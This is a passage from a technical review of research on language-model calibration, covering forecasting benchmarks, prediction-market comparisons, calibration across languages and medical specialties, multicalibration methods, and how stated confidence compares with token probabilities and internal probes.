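Opus had a lower, and so better, Brier score on the newer events. But their outcomes were also more one-sided, which makes a low score easier to get, and the model's advantage over the base rate shrank from 0.026 to 0.022. Its resolution fell, as expected if it knew less about these events. Its calibration error didn't rise, so it probably stated less extreme probabilities for them, as it should. The errors of the four Claude models in the study also became more alike, with their average correlation rising from 0.53 to 0.75. Li, Li and Cong interpret this as a sign that all four stayed near the base rate. The margins of error for the two periods overlap, so the evidence is only suggestive.

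Forecasts that stayed near the base rate also improved little on it. On the newer events, the Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), while always stating the base rate would have scored 0.216. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, did worse than the base rate, scoring 0.234.

### The most confident forecasts on KalshiBench

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. All resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, and 40% resolved "yes". The last three columns of the table below give error rates for only the answers above the given confidence level.

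| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Wrong above 70% | Wrong above 80% | Wrong above 90% | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 27.1% | 23.1% | 20.8% | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 24.7% | 23.6% | 14.7% | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 25.9% | 29.9% | 31.1% | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 30.3% | 28.3% | 27.7% | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 32.3% | 32.6% | 32.4% | 0.297 |

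A calibrated model would be wrong less than 10% of the time when its confidence is above 90%. Qwen3-235B was wrong about a third of the time at every confidence threshold, so relying only on its most confident answers would not have helped a user avoid errors. Only Claude and DeepSeek-V3.2 made clearly fewer errors as their confidence rose.

The published ECE values are probably too high for most of the models. The prompt asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", but several models seem to have often stated their confidence in whichever answer they gave. GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions, yet stated 50% or more on all but one. The ECE calculation then treats a confident "no" as a confident "yes". Nel reports that GPT-5.2 was right on only 33.7% of the questions in its highest confidence bin, but that figure is the share of events in the bin that happened.

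If GPT-5.2's numbers were its confidence in its own answers, it was overconfident by 15 points on average, about the same as Qwen3-235B. That is still a large gap, but it doesn't support Nel's conclusion that long reasoning made GPT-5.2's calibration by far the worst. The finding that four of the five models did worse than the base rate is doubtful for the same reason. The table's error rates are more reliable, because they appear to treat a 10% chance of "yes" as 90% confidence in "no".

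### From a market's opening to its close

KalshiBench's questions all resolved within 46 days of each other, and each model answered them once. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, instead followed ten models through the lives of 150 Kalshi markets. Each model made forecasts when 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% of the time between a market's opening and close had passed. It did so once with web search, limited to pages from before that date, and once without. The models never saw the market price, which served as the benchmark:

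$$\mathrm{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{BS}_{\text{model}}}{\mathrm{BS}_{\text{market}}}$$

A positive Brier skill score means that the model beat the market. With search, four of the ten models beat it just after it opened, but all ten were far behind it by the end.

| With search | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.17 | +0.06 | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.09 | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.60 | −0.96 |
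| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.08 | −0.25 | −0.37 | −0.51 | −0.73 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.13 | −0.40 | −0.96 | −1.02 | −1.33 |

These skill scores can fall even when the forecasts improve, because they measure the model against the market. If the market's Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.05 and a model's improves from 0.17 to 0.09, the skill score drops from +0.15 to −0.80.

Search improved every model's overall score, with the largest gains just before the close. It made forecasts worse in six of the 50 combinations of model and time point. On political questions, GPT-5.2 scored −0.005 without search, almost matching the market, but −0.48 with it.

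Lee and colleagues also grouped the forecasts by how uncertain the market was. Seven models beat the market when its price was within ten points of 50%, but none did when the price was above 90% or below 10%. The formula for the Brier score explains part of this difference. If an event's true probability is $q$ and a forecaster states $p$, the expected score is $q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$. Missing by ten points raises the expected score by 4% when the true probability is 50%, but by 21% when it is 95%. A cautious model that gives 85% when it should give 95% therefore gets a poor skill score on these markets, and that score doesn't distinguish its caution from another model's confident mistakes.

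*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports absolute Brier scores for twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 230 Polymarket events. The score adds up the squared errors over all of an event's possible outcomes. Most of these events have several, so giving every outcome the same probability scores 0.771. Between the first and last third of an event's life, the average score of models with research tools improved from 0.670 to 0.606, while the market's improved from 0.597 to 0.438. Models without tools had no new information and stayed near 0.769 throughout.

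Without tools, four of the twelve models scored worse than 0.771, the Brier score for giving every outcome equal probability. Yet their favoured outcome was right 31% to 36% of the time, compared with 23% for a random choice. They had some information, but their probabilities were too extreme for how much they had. If a model's probabilities are mixed with equal ones, with weight λ on the model's, the Brier score is an upward-curving quadratic in λ. For these four models, it is higher at λ = 1 than at λ = 0, so its lowest point is below λ = ½. Each would therefore have scored best with its probabilities moved more than halfway towards equal ones.

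### Events 7, 30 and 60 days away

A more direct test of distance comes from Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, who compared two ways of turning the same evidence into a forecast. In the usual one, the model reads everything and states its probabilities. In theirs, the model judges each piece of evidence separately, and a formula combines the judgments with a base rate:

$$P(\theta \mid e_1,\dots,e_n) \propto P_0(\theta)\prod_{i} P_i(e_i \mid \theta)$$

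Here $P_0(\theta)$ is the base rate of outcome θ, and $P_i(e_i \mid \theta)$ is how likely the evidence $e_i$ would be if θ were the true outcome. Weak evidence is about equally likely under every outcome, so it leaves the forecast close to the base rate.

The usual forecasts were more overconfident than the combined ones by 13.3 points for events 7 days away and by 23.3 points for events 60 days away. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to a model that reads everything at once still strongly favoring one outcome when the evidence becomes less direct. Because the figures are differences between two methods, some of the increase could come from the combined forecasts becoming more cautious. But this measure of overconfidence can't be negative, so the usual forecasts were overconfident by at least 23.3 points at 60 days. The events at the three distances may also differ in subject.

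A cleaner test would ask about the same quantity at several distances. ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions whose answers nobody knows yet, does this with economic data, share prices and other series. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) used 200 such questions, with 591 outcomes at distances such as 7, 30 and 90 days, but its main results combine them into one score. Distance also doesn't make all of these questions harder. A share is about as likely to rise as to fall over any of these periods, so a good forecast would stay near 50% at every distance.

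### Prediction-market prices as a human comparison

A prediction-market contract pays one dollar if an event happens, so traders read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* estimates calibration slopes for such prices from trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. In these results for Kalshi, a slope above 1 usually means that prices are too close to 50%:

| Subject | Last hour | 1 to 2 days before | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |
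|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

The average slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead, although about half of the variation between groups of trades is noise. Market prices for distant events therefore tend to be underconfident, meaning too close to 50 cents, whereas economists were too confident about distant growth. A slope of 1.83 means that a political contract priced at 70 cents has about an 83% chance of paying out.

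This affects any comparison that uses the market as its benchmark. A model that stated 83% for that contract would have a skill score of about +0.10 just from correcting the market's underconfidence. This may explain some of the models' early lead in TimeSeek, but it can't be the whole explanation, because all ten models scored worse than the market on political questions, where prices are most underconfident.

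### Live results in 2026

*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The comparison relies on extrapolation because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question on the forecasting site Metaculus in summer 2026. The gap was far from significant, and a year earlier it had been 20 points. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026) says that specialised systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind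 the specialised ones.

It is less clear how much of this skill is independent of the market. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells human superforecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the question, but *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found a related pattern among the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. On market questions, 442 of them scored worse than the price they were given, and none was reliably better. A system that copies prices also copies the market's caution about distant events, so its forecasts reveal little about how the model itself would adjust its confidence for distance.

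### Leaked answers, selected questions and single outcomes

Live benchmarks avoid leaked answers because nobody knows the outcomes yet, but tests on past events can't fully avoid them. Murphy used four layers of protection, and a check still found information from after the forecast date in 1.5% of the remaining search results. If leaks are independent, a forecast that draws on 20 results has a 26% chance of including at least one. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, mentions incorrect dates in Google's index as a possible cause. Leaks can make a distant event as easy to forecast as a near one, so high confidence looks justified when it would not be in real use.

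Training data can also leak answers. In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 forecast 1,152 newer events, about 480 of which had resolved before its training cutoff in January 2026. Its score was no better than those of the other Claude models, so the effect was probably small.

The choice of questions can distort comparisons between distances. Ye and colleagues removed events that were nearly certain according to market prices, and favoured forecast dates with large price movements or a lot of news. TimeSeek's markets lasted between 2 and 337 days, so a forecast made at the opening could be anywhere from two days to eleven months ahead. Using only resolved questions is also a problem, because a question such as "Will the minister resign by December?" can resolve to "yes" at any time but to "no" only in December. A sample taken in the summer therefore contains too many events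 that happened.

Each event also has only one outcome, however many forecasts it receives, so TimeSeek's 15,000 forecasts can be checked against only 150 outcomes. In KalshiBench, Claude Opus 4.5 gave 20 events a chance of at least 90%, and 14 of them happened. With so few events, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that in 2026 AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. AI did solve one. One miss doesn't prove that the forecast was badly calibrated. Alexander's stronger evidence is that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, but those misses aren't independent, since a single wrong belief about the speed of progress could have caused them all.

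## Comparisons across subjects, languages and a deployed product

Many studies compare a model's confidence with its accuracy across groups of inputs, such as subjects, languages or kinds of mistake, without altering the questions. These inputs are closer to what users ask than questions built to a set difficulty, but the comparisons are harder to interpret because the groups differ in more than difficulty.

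### A model that is almost always 99% sure

Apple ships a language model of about 3 billion parameters on its devices and lets outside developers build it into their apps. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited this model on about 2,900 trivia and exam questions. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, its AUROC was 0.471 and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 70.1 points.

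When a model gives nearly every answer the same confidence, ECE is the distance between that confidence and the model's accuracy. The ECE here implies that the model was right about 29% of the time. GPT-4 also gave nearly every answer the same confidence on school mathematics, but its ECE was low because it was nearly always right. Pandey and colleagues call the large ECE "partly mechanical" and give more weight to the AUROC.

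As a remedy, they tried asking the model each question five times and withholding the answer when the replies disagreed. On a small set of factual questions, accuracy among the remaining answers rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, while ECE fell from 57.2 to 17.2 points. Accuracy and ECE add up to about 100 both times, as they would if the model always stated 100% confidence. ECE improved because the system withheld 72% of the answers, not because the model's confidence became more accurate.

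The AUROC was slightly but clearly below 0.5, so confidence was, if anything, higher on wrong answers. The slope of error on uncertainty is harder to estimate because stated uncertainty barely varies. Pandey and colleagues' margin of error for mean confidence implies a standard deviation of only about 4 points. Even with 2,900 independent questions, the slope would have a standard error of about 0.2.

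In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, which covers the Chinese nurse licensing exam, GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 on 232 of 237 questions. It got 29% of those wrong, compared with four of the other five. But five answers are too few to estimate how the error rate changes with confidence, and only four of the model's 71 mistakes had a confidence rating below 8.

Apple's model was also asked 110 questions built on a false premise, such as the existence of something that doesn't exist. It declined or challenged the premise 31% of the time and answered the other 69%, always with at least 80% confidence. On 150 ordinary questions, it declined less than 1% of the time. The false premises therefore made the model more likely to decline, but they could hardly have lowered its stated confidence when it did answer.

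The three other small models in the audit had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, so Apple's model is not the only one whose confidence is uninformative. Pandey and colleagues didn't record which software version they tested, and a later update may behave differently. They also required answers to match the key exactly after minor tidying, which can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. When confidence is stuck near 100%, each percentage point of answers wrongly rejected adds almost one point to ECE.

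### Translation and local knowledge

A question can be hard for a model because the model handles the language badly or doesn't know the facts. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tried to separate these causes with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kale translated trivia, mathematics and logic questions from English into Marathi, a language of western India. Three native speakers also wrote 201 new questions from Marathi news reports. The models stated their confidence before answering and again after seeing their own answer.

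| ECE | English trivia | Same trivia in Marathi | Local Marathi questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, before answering | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, after answering | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after answering | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.255 |

Translation changed ECE little for GPT-5.4 and somewhat more for Claude, while the local questions raised it sharply for both. The rise was much smaller when the models gave their confidence after answering, so trying to answer seems to have helped them recognize some of what they didn't know. The tables don't give accuracy, so they don't show whether confidence on the local questions fell too little, stayed the same or rose.

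The local questions differ from the trivia in other ways. One asks which city a party leader was touring in 2023, and the only accepted answer is Solapur, although a politician may well tour several cities in a year. Native speakers marked the local answers by hand and gave partial credit, while the trivia answers were marked by automatic matching. Kale acknowledges that local content alone may not explain the gap.

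*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) comes closer to measuring a slope. It compares 25 models on the same questions in English and 13 other languages. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average, with losses of about two points in Spanish or Chinese, 7.3 in Swahili and 7.8 in Tamil. The paper's main measure is the change in confidence minus the change in accuracy, which it calls the gap. The gap and the accuracy lost together give the slope of uncertainty on error:

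$$\text{slope} = 1 - \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{accuracy lost}}$$

If accuracy fell by 8 points and confidence by 2, the gap would be 6 points and the slope 0.25. Confidence fell less than accuracy in nearly every language, so the slopes were below 1. The largest gaps were on safety questions in Swahili and knowledge questions in Tamil. On reasoning questions, the gap stayed near zero although accuracy fell, so the slope was close to 1. For languages where accuracy fell by only two points, any single slope would be very imprecise.

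A model can also be less confident where it is more accurate. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged how hard texts from the children's encyclopedia Vikidia were to read. It was right more often on the French texts than on the English ones (94.7% against 88.7%), but its average confidence was lower (7.6 against 8.0 on a scale from 1 to 9). It may have been less confident because the language was unfamiliar, even though the task happened to be easier in French.

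Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, gave models multiple-choice tests in seven languages and found that they were best calibrated in English. They also found that people's understanding of phrases expressing doubt differs between languages. A hedge that is well calibrated in English may therefore mislead readers in translation.

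### Equal questions or equal accuracy

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared English with African languages and found that models' confidence separated right from wrong answers far better in English. This could be because models know English better or simply because they get more answers right in it. When the researchers compared questions that were equally hard in English, most of the advantage remained. When they instead matched accuracy between the languages, it nearly disappeared, and on one set of questions confidence separated right from wrong answers better in the African languages.

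The first comparison shows that the model's stated confidence is less informative when the same question is asked in an African language than in English. The second suggests that lower accuracy may account for most of this difference, but the evidence is weak because the accuracies were close mainly where both were near chance. When a model is guessing in both languages, it has little knowledge for its confidence to reflect.

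### Why invented answers carry the most confidence

Kale also had two people sort 200 wrong answers by type. Confidence was highest for answers with invented facts, averaging 84% before the model answered and 76% afterwards. It was lowest for failures of reasoning, with gaps in knowledge in between.

The definitions account for some of this ranking. An answer counted as invented if the model "confidently generated" false facts, and as a knowledge gap if the model lacked the information or openly hedged. The annotators were therefore partly sorting answers by how confident they sounded, so it isn't surprising that the model's stated confidence followed the same pattern. Their close agreement shows only that they applied the definitions consistently. In a fairer test, the confident or hesitant wording would be hidden, and annotators would judge only whether the facts in the answer exist.

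A well-calibrated model can still be highly confident in its wrong answers. If it states 76% confidence on every question and gets 76% right, its mistakes also carry 76% confidence. To show that models tend to be overconfident when they invent things, researchers would need to pick a feature they can see before marking an answer, such as a reference to an obscure theorem, and compare the model's stated confidence in answers with that feature to how often those answers are right.

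### Medical specialties and programming languages

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 medical specialties using 100 exam questions from each. The six models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Average ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases, where the models were most accurate, to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where they were least accurate and overconfident.

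The best of these figures may be indistinguishable from perfect calibration. On 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.04 by chance alone if its answers fell evenly into three bins. The figure for preventive medicine is too high to be due to chance. But Boie and colleagues didn't control for difficulty, and they suggest that the right answers in that field may be more debatable. A disputed answer key lowers measured accuracy without giving the model any reason to be less confident.

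*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in questions about 37 programming languages. Six models were more overconfident about rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog than about Python. The title refers to the claim that people with little skill overrate themselves most, but a model that stated the same confidence for every language would produce the same result. The paper's correlations are unreliable, since it prints identical values for the comparisons across languages and across models.

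### More confident models and more confident answers

Some of the least accurate models state the most confidence. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) gave twelve older models 655 medical exam questions, each in three wordings. The models stated their confidence by dividing 100% among the four options. Across models, the correlation between accuracy and confidence was −0.40.

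Omar and colleagues report this correlation as highly significant (p = 0.001). That p-value is consistent with counting each of the twelve models once in each of five specialties, for 60 cases, but a model's results in different specialties aren't independent. If each model is counted only once, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The tendency is therefore uncertain even for this group of models.

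It also says nothing about whether one model's confidence falls when it is more likely to be wrong. Omar and colleagues addressed that separately and found that confidence was at most a few points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. One can turn this difference into the slope of error on uncertainty. If $e$ is the error rate, $d$ is the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers, and $u$ is stated uncertainty, then

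$$\beta = \frac{e(1-e)\,d}{\mathrm{Var}(u)}$$

The slopes below use the published averages and standard deviations.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Right minus wrong | Slope of error on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 69.7% | 3.2 points | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | 5.4 points | 0.42 |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.1% | 1.2 points | 0.05 |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 57.3% | 5.9 points | 0.25 |
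| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | −1.9 points | −0.14 |

Each slope has a margin of error of about 0.2 to 0.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's confidence differed by only three points between right and wrong answers, but its confidence varied little overall. Even a calibrated model with the same spread of confidence would show a difference of six points. Qwen2-7B was more confident when it was wrong, although its slope is within the margin of error of zero.

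In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether a user choosing between two models' answers should take the more confident one. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could solve each question, yes or no. When one model said yes and another said no, the model that said yes was hardly more likely to do better. This small advantage disappeared once Moran and Whiting adjusted for differences in overall accuracy.

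The models largely agreed about which factual questions looked hard, but differed in how readily they said yes when asked about their confidence. A more confident model therefore mostly has a lower threshold for saying yes, not better knowledge of the question. Mathematics looked like an exception only because reasoning models tried to solve the problem when asked about their confidence. Yes-or-no replies are a coarse measure, and percentages might contain somewhat more information.

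### Calibration on many groups at once

If confidence is too high in one subject and too low in another, a developer can correct each subject separately. That becomes difficult when groups overlap, since a question can be medical, in Marathi and about a recent event. Multicalibration allows for such overlaps. For every group $S$ and every stated value $v$, it requires

$$\bigl|\,P(\text{correct} \mid x \in S,\ f(x)=v) - v\,\bigr| \le \alpha$$

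where $f(x)$ is the confidence and $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* explains why large groups aren't enough. A lender could give every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The predictions would be calibrated for the community, but they would harm the members who are much more likely to repay.

Suppose a model states 80% confidence in 400 answers, with 100 of each kind in this table, which shows the share of right answers:

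| | English | Marathi | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Other | 85% | 75% | 80% |
| Both subjects | 90% | 70% | 80% |

The model is perfectly calibrated on medical questions and on other questions, but it is ten points underconfident in English and ten points overconfident in Marathi. Changing its confidence to 90% in English and 70% in Marathi calibrates it in both languages. But medical answers given with 90% confidence are then right 95% of the time, so the model is no longer calibrated by subject.

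The usual algorithm therefore works in rounds. In each round, it checks all the groups and finds the combination of group and stated confidence with the largest error, weighted by the number of answers. It then replaces that stated confidence with the observed accuracy. Each correction lowers the Brier score by the share of answers affected times the square of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so the process must end. In the example, if the tolerance is small enough, it ends with each of the four kinds at its own accuracy. Average confidence then differs between any two groups by as much as accuracy does, so the slope of uncertainty on error is 1.

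Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, scored answers from Qwen3-8B. They corrected the scores first by topic, then added groups based on how the model had reasoned. After the topic correction, 87 computer security answers had scores of 70% to 80%. Their average score was 76.1%, close to their accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was 50% on the 34 questions where the model had considered several plausible answers, and 91% on the other 53.

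Correcting for both topic and reasoning cut the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with correcting for topic alone. But most of the total improvement came from applying a single correction to all answers. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, this lowered the score from 0.233 to 0.137. Correcting for topic lowered it to 0.127, and correcting for both topic and reasoning lowered it to 0.112.

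*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies the method to a model that compares two answers and states how confident it is that people will prefer the first. Such judges tend to favour answers that are long, appear in a particular position or come from their own model family. The correction cut the calibration error associated with position by a median of 64%, with length by 60% and with model family by 46%. Naming these groups reduced the errors further. The guarantees are weaker for rare groups, which provide few examples to learn from.

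*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) was the first to apply multicalibration to language models. It tested older models such as Mistral-7B and used the token probability of "True" as confidence. On law questions, multicalibration reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from about 36 points to 9. A single correction for all subjects achieved nearly as much, reducing the gap to about 10.

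All of these methods need marked answers from the setting where people will use the model, and such data are scarce. Pandey and colleagues audited a deployed product, but with trivia and exam questions. The CaLLM researchers used the largest collection of ordinary conversations in these studies, with 53,800 comparisons in which people wrote their own prompts and chose the better of two answers. The collection does not record whether the chosen answers were right.

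## Token probabilities and internal activity compared with words

When a model's stated confidence barely falls as its errors increase, the model may lack information about its errors, or it may have that information but not express it in words. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by comparing stated confidence with the same model's token probabilities and internal activity.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

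*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probability in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model answered eight sets of questions with fixed options, on subjects from grammar to general knowledge, and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Across individual questions, the correlation between this rating and the token probability of the chosen option averaged only 0.135.

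The two measures were more closely related when averaged over whole sets of questions, with a correlation of 0.48. Much of that correlation comes from instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, because instruction-tuned models tend to have higher values on both measures. The correlation was 0.26 among base models alone and about zero among instruction-tuned models.

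In base models, stated confidence and token probabilities agreed more closely as model size increased. Smaller base models mostly rated their confidence at 8 or 10, while larger ones used more varied ratings. In instruction-tuned models, agreement stayed flat or declined with size because the larger models' token probabilities were nearly all close to 1. Instruction-tuned models were also less well calibrated on both measures. Their stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.29, compared with 0.19 for base models, and their token probabilities had an ECE of about 0.29, compared with 0.13 to 0.14 for base models.

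Eight tasks are too few to show whether the two measures agree more on easier tasks. Zhang and colleagues related each task's correlation to its accuracy, adjusted for guessing, and found a slope of 0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.84 to 1.56. Even a clear result would not show that either measure falls when errors grow, because two measures can agree perfectly while both stay too high.

Stated confidence also changed with wording unrelated to the question. In a test on three models, opening the prompt with praise raised average confidence from 8.4 to 8.8 out of 10 and lowered its correlation with token probability from 0.27 to 0.13. Asking the models to report their token probabilities made no significant difference.

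*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained only 4.9% of the variance in stated confidence. The rest could be noise or information that the token probabilities lack. At least some of the variation in stated confidence is useful. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question 16 times, the majority answer was right 73% of the time, and weighting the votes by stated confidence raised this to 78%. But *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the choice of measurement can change whether token probabilities or stated confidence looks better, even for the same answers.

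*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* replaces the confidence the model writes with an expected value computed from the probabilities of the digits. If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, the expected value is 10 × 8.7 + 3 = 90. A model that writes 95 for nearly every question may still have different expected values for easy and hard ones.

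### Collapsed scores on scientific questions

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) compared several measures of confidence on science and mathematics questions. The hardest set, GPQA, contains graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search. Twelve open models from 2024 and 2025, including Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b, gave 685,000 long answers. The researchers applied every measure to the same answers, so differences between the measures can't come from random variation in the answers.

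The stated scores bunched at a few high values. For instruction-tuned models, they showed no relation to accuracy, though the gpt-oss models did somewhat better on the hardest questions. The probability a model assigns to "True", a measure Kadavath and colleagues introduced, was also close to 1 for many models whether the answer was right or wrong. Another method multiplies the confidence values of all the tokens in an answer, which pushes the score of any long answer towards zero. For example, multiplying 500 values of 0.99 gives 0.007.

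In a separate test with up to 20 models, Müller and colleagues measured the token probabilities of the option letters. Many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one letter. Reasoning models differed by developer. Both gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral also put nearly all their probability on one letter, while Qwen3 and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept theirs spread across the options.

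ECE was much higher on GPQA and school mathematics than on MMLU, the broad set of exam questions. One would expect this from collapsed probabilities, because ECE is then roughly the error rate.

### Agreement in meaning among repeated answers

The only measure in the benchmark that did well was agreement among repeated answers, which Xiong and colleagues also used. It does not depend on how confident any single answer looks. The researchers collected ten replies to each question, used a further prompt to extract the final result from each reply, and grouped the results that meant the same thing. Each reply's confidence is the share of replies in its group.

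Suppose a model answers a question about a train's speed ten times. Seven replies give 40 metres per second, though some write it as 144 km/h, two give 36 metres per second and one gives 11. Each reply's confidence is the share of the ten replies that give the same speed, so the three answers get 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Müller and colleagues' formula leaves out the reply being judged, which would give 6/9, 1/9 and 0. The scores they report are in tenths, so their program seems to count that reply too.

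Müller and colleagues found that judgments were more often right when more of the model's repeated replies agreed on them, across models and types of question. However, the correlation they use to summarise this finding can easily be high on multiple-choice questions. They ask about each option separately, ten times, and the model can only judge it "correct" or "incorrect". If the replies split seven to three, exactly one of the two groups is right, so replies with a score of 0.3 are wrong as often as those with a score of 0.7 are right.

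If the majority were right 80% of the time whatever its size, a majority of ten out of ten would be no more reliable than six out of ten. Accuracy would be 20% for scores below 0.5, 50% at 0.5 and 80% above it, and the correlation between score and accuracy over the ten score levels would still be about 0.90. The result for arithmetic questions is more informative because the replies can contain many different answers.

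*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reaches a less favourable conclusion about reasoning. Repeated answers from its base models were well calibrated when the models answered directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, but poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, training on example answers preserved calibration fairly well, but further training on preferences between answers did not. Training on examples rewards a model for matching how often each answer occurs, whereas preference training rewards it for producing the preferred answer. Müller and colleagues found good calibration in models that had further training and reasoned step by step. The lenient way they summarised their results may explain part of the disagreement.

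Answers varied more on GPQA and on SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, so agreement fell as questions got harder, as it should. If agreement were perfectly calibrated on every set, its average would fall exactly as much as accuracy, and the slope of uncertainty on error would be 1. A correlation can't establish that the slope is 1. Agreement also fails completely when a model makes the same mistake every time, since ten identical wrong answers get a confidence of 1.

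### Finding directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Other researchers examine the numbers inside the model, known as activations, rather than its answers. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three small models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They had each model answer every question 50 times and recorded its success rate. They then trained a probe to predict that rate from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with success rates averaged over groups of questions.

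They trained another probe to predict stated confidence, using a prompt that asked the model to rate its chances without solving the problem. The cosine between the two probes' directions, $a$ and $b$, measures how closely they align:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04. This measure is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

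A cosine near 0 is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Suppose two units in a network almost always rise and fall together. A probe that reads only one is perpendicular to a probe that reads only the other, yet their readings are nearly identical. Random directions would also give a cosine near 0, as with the probe for outdated facts.

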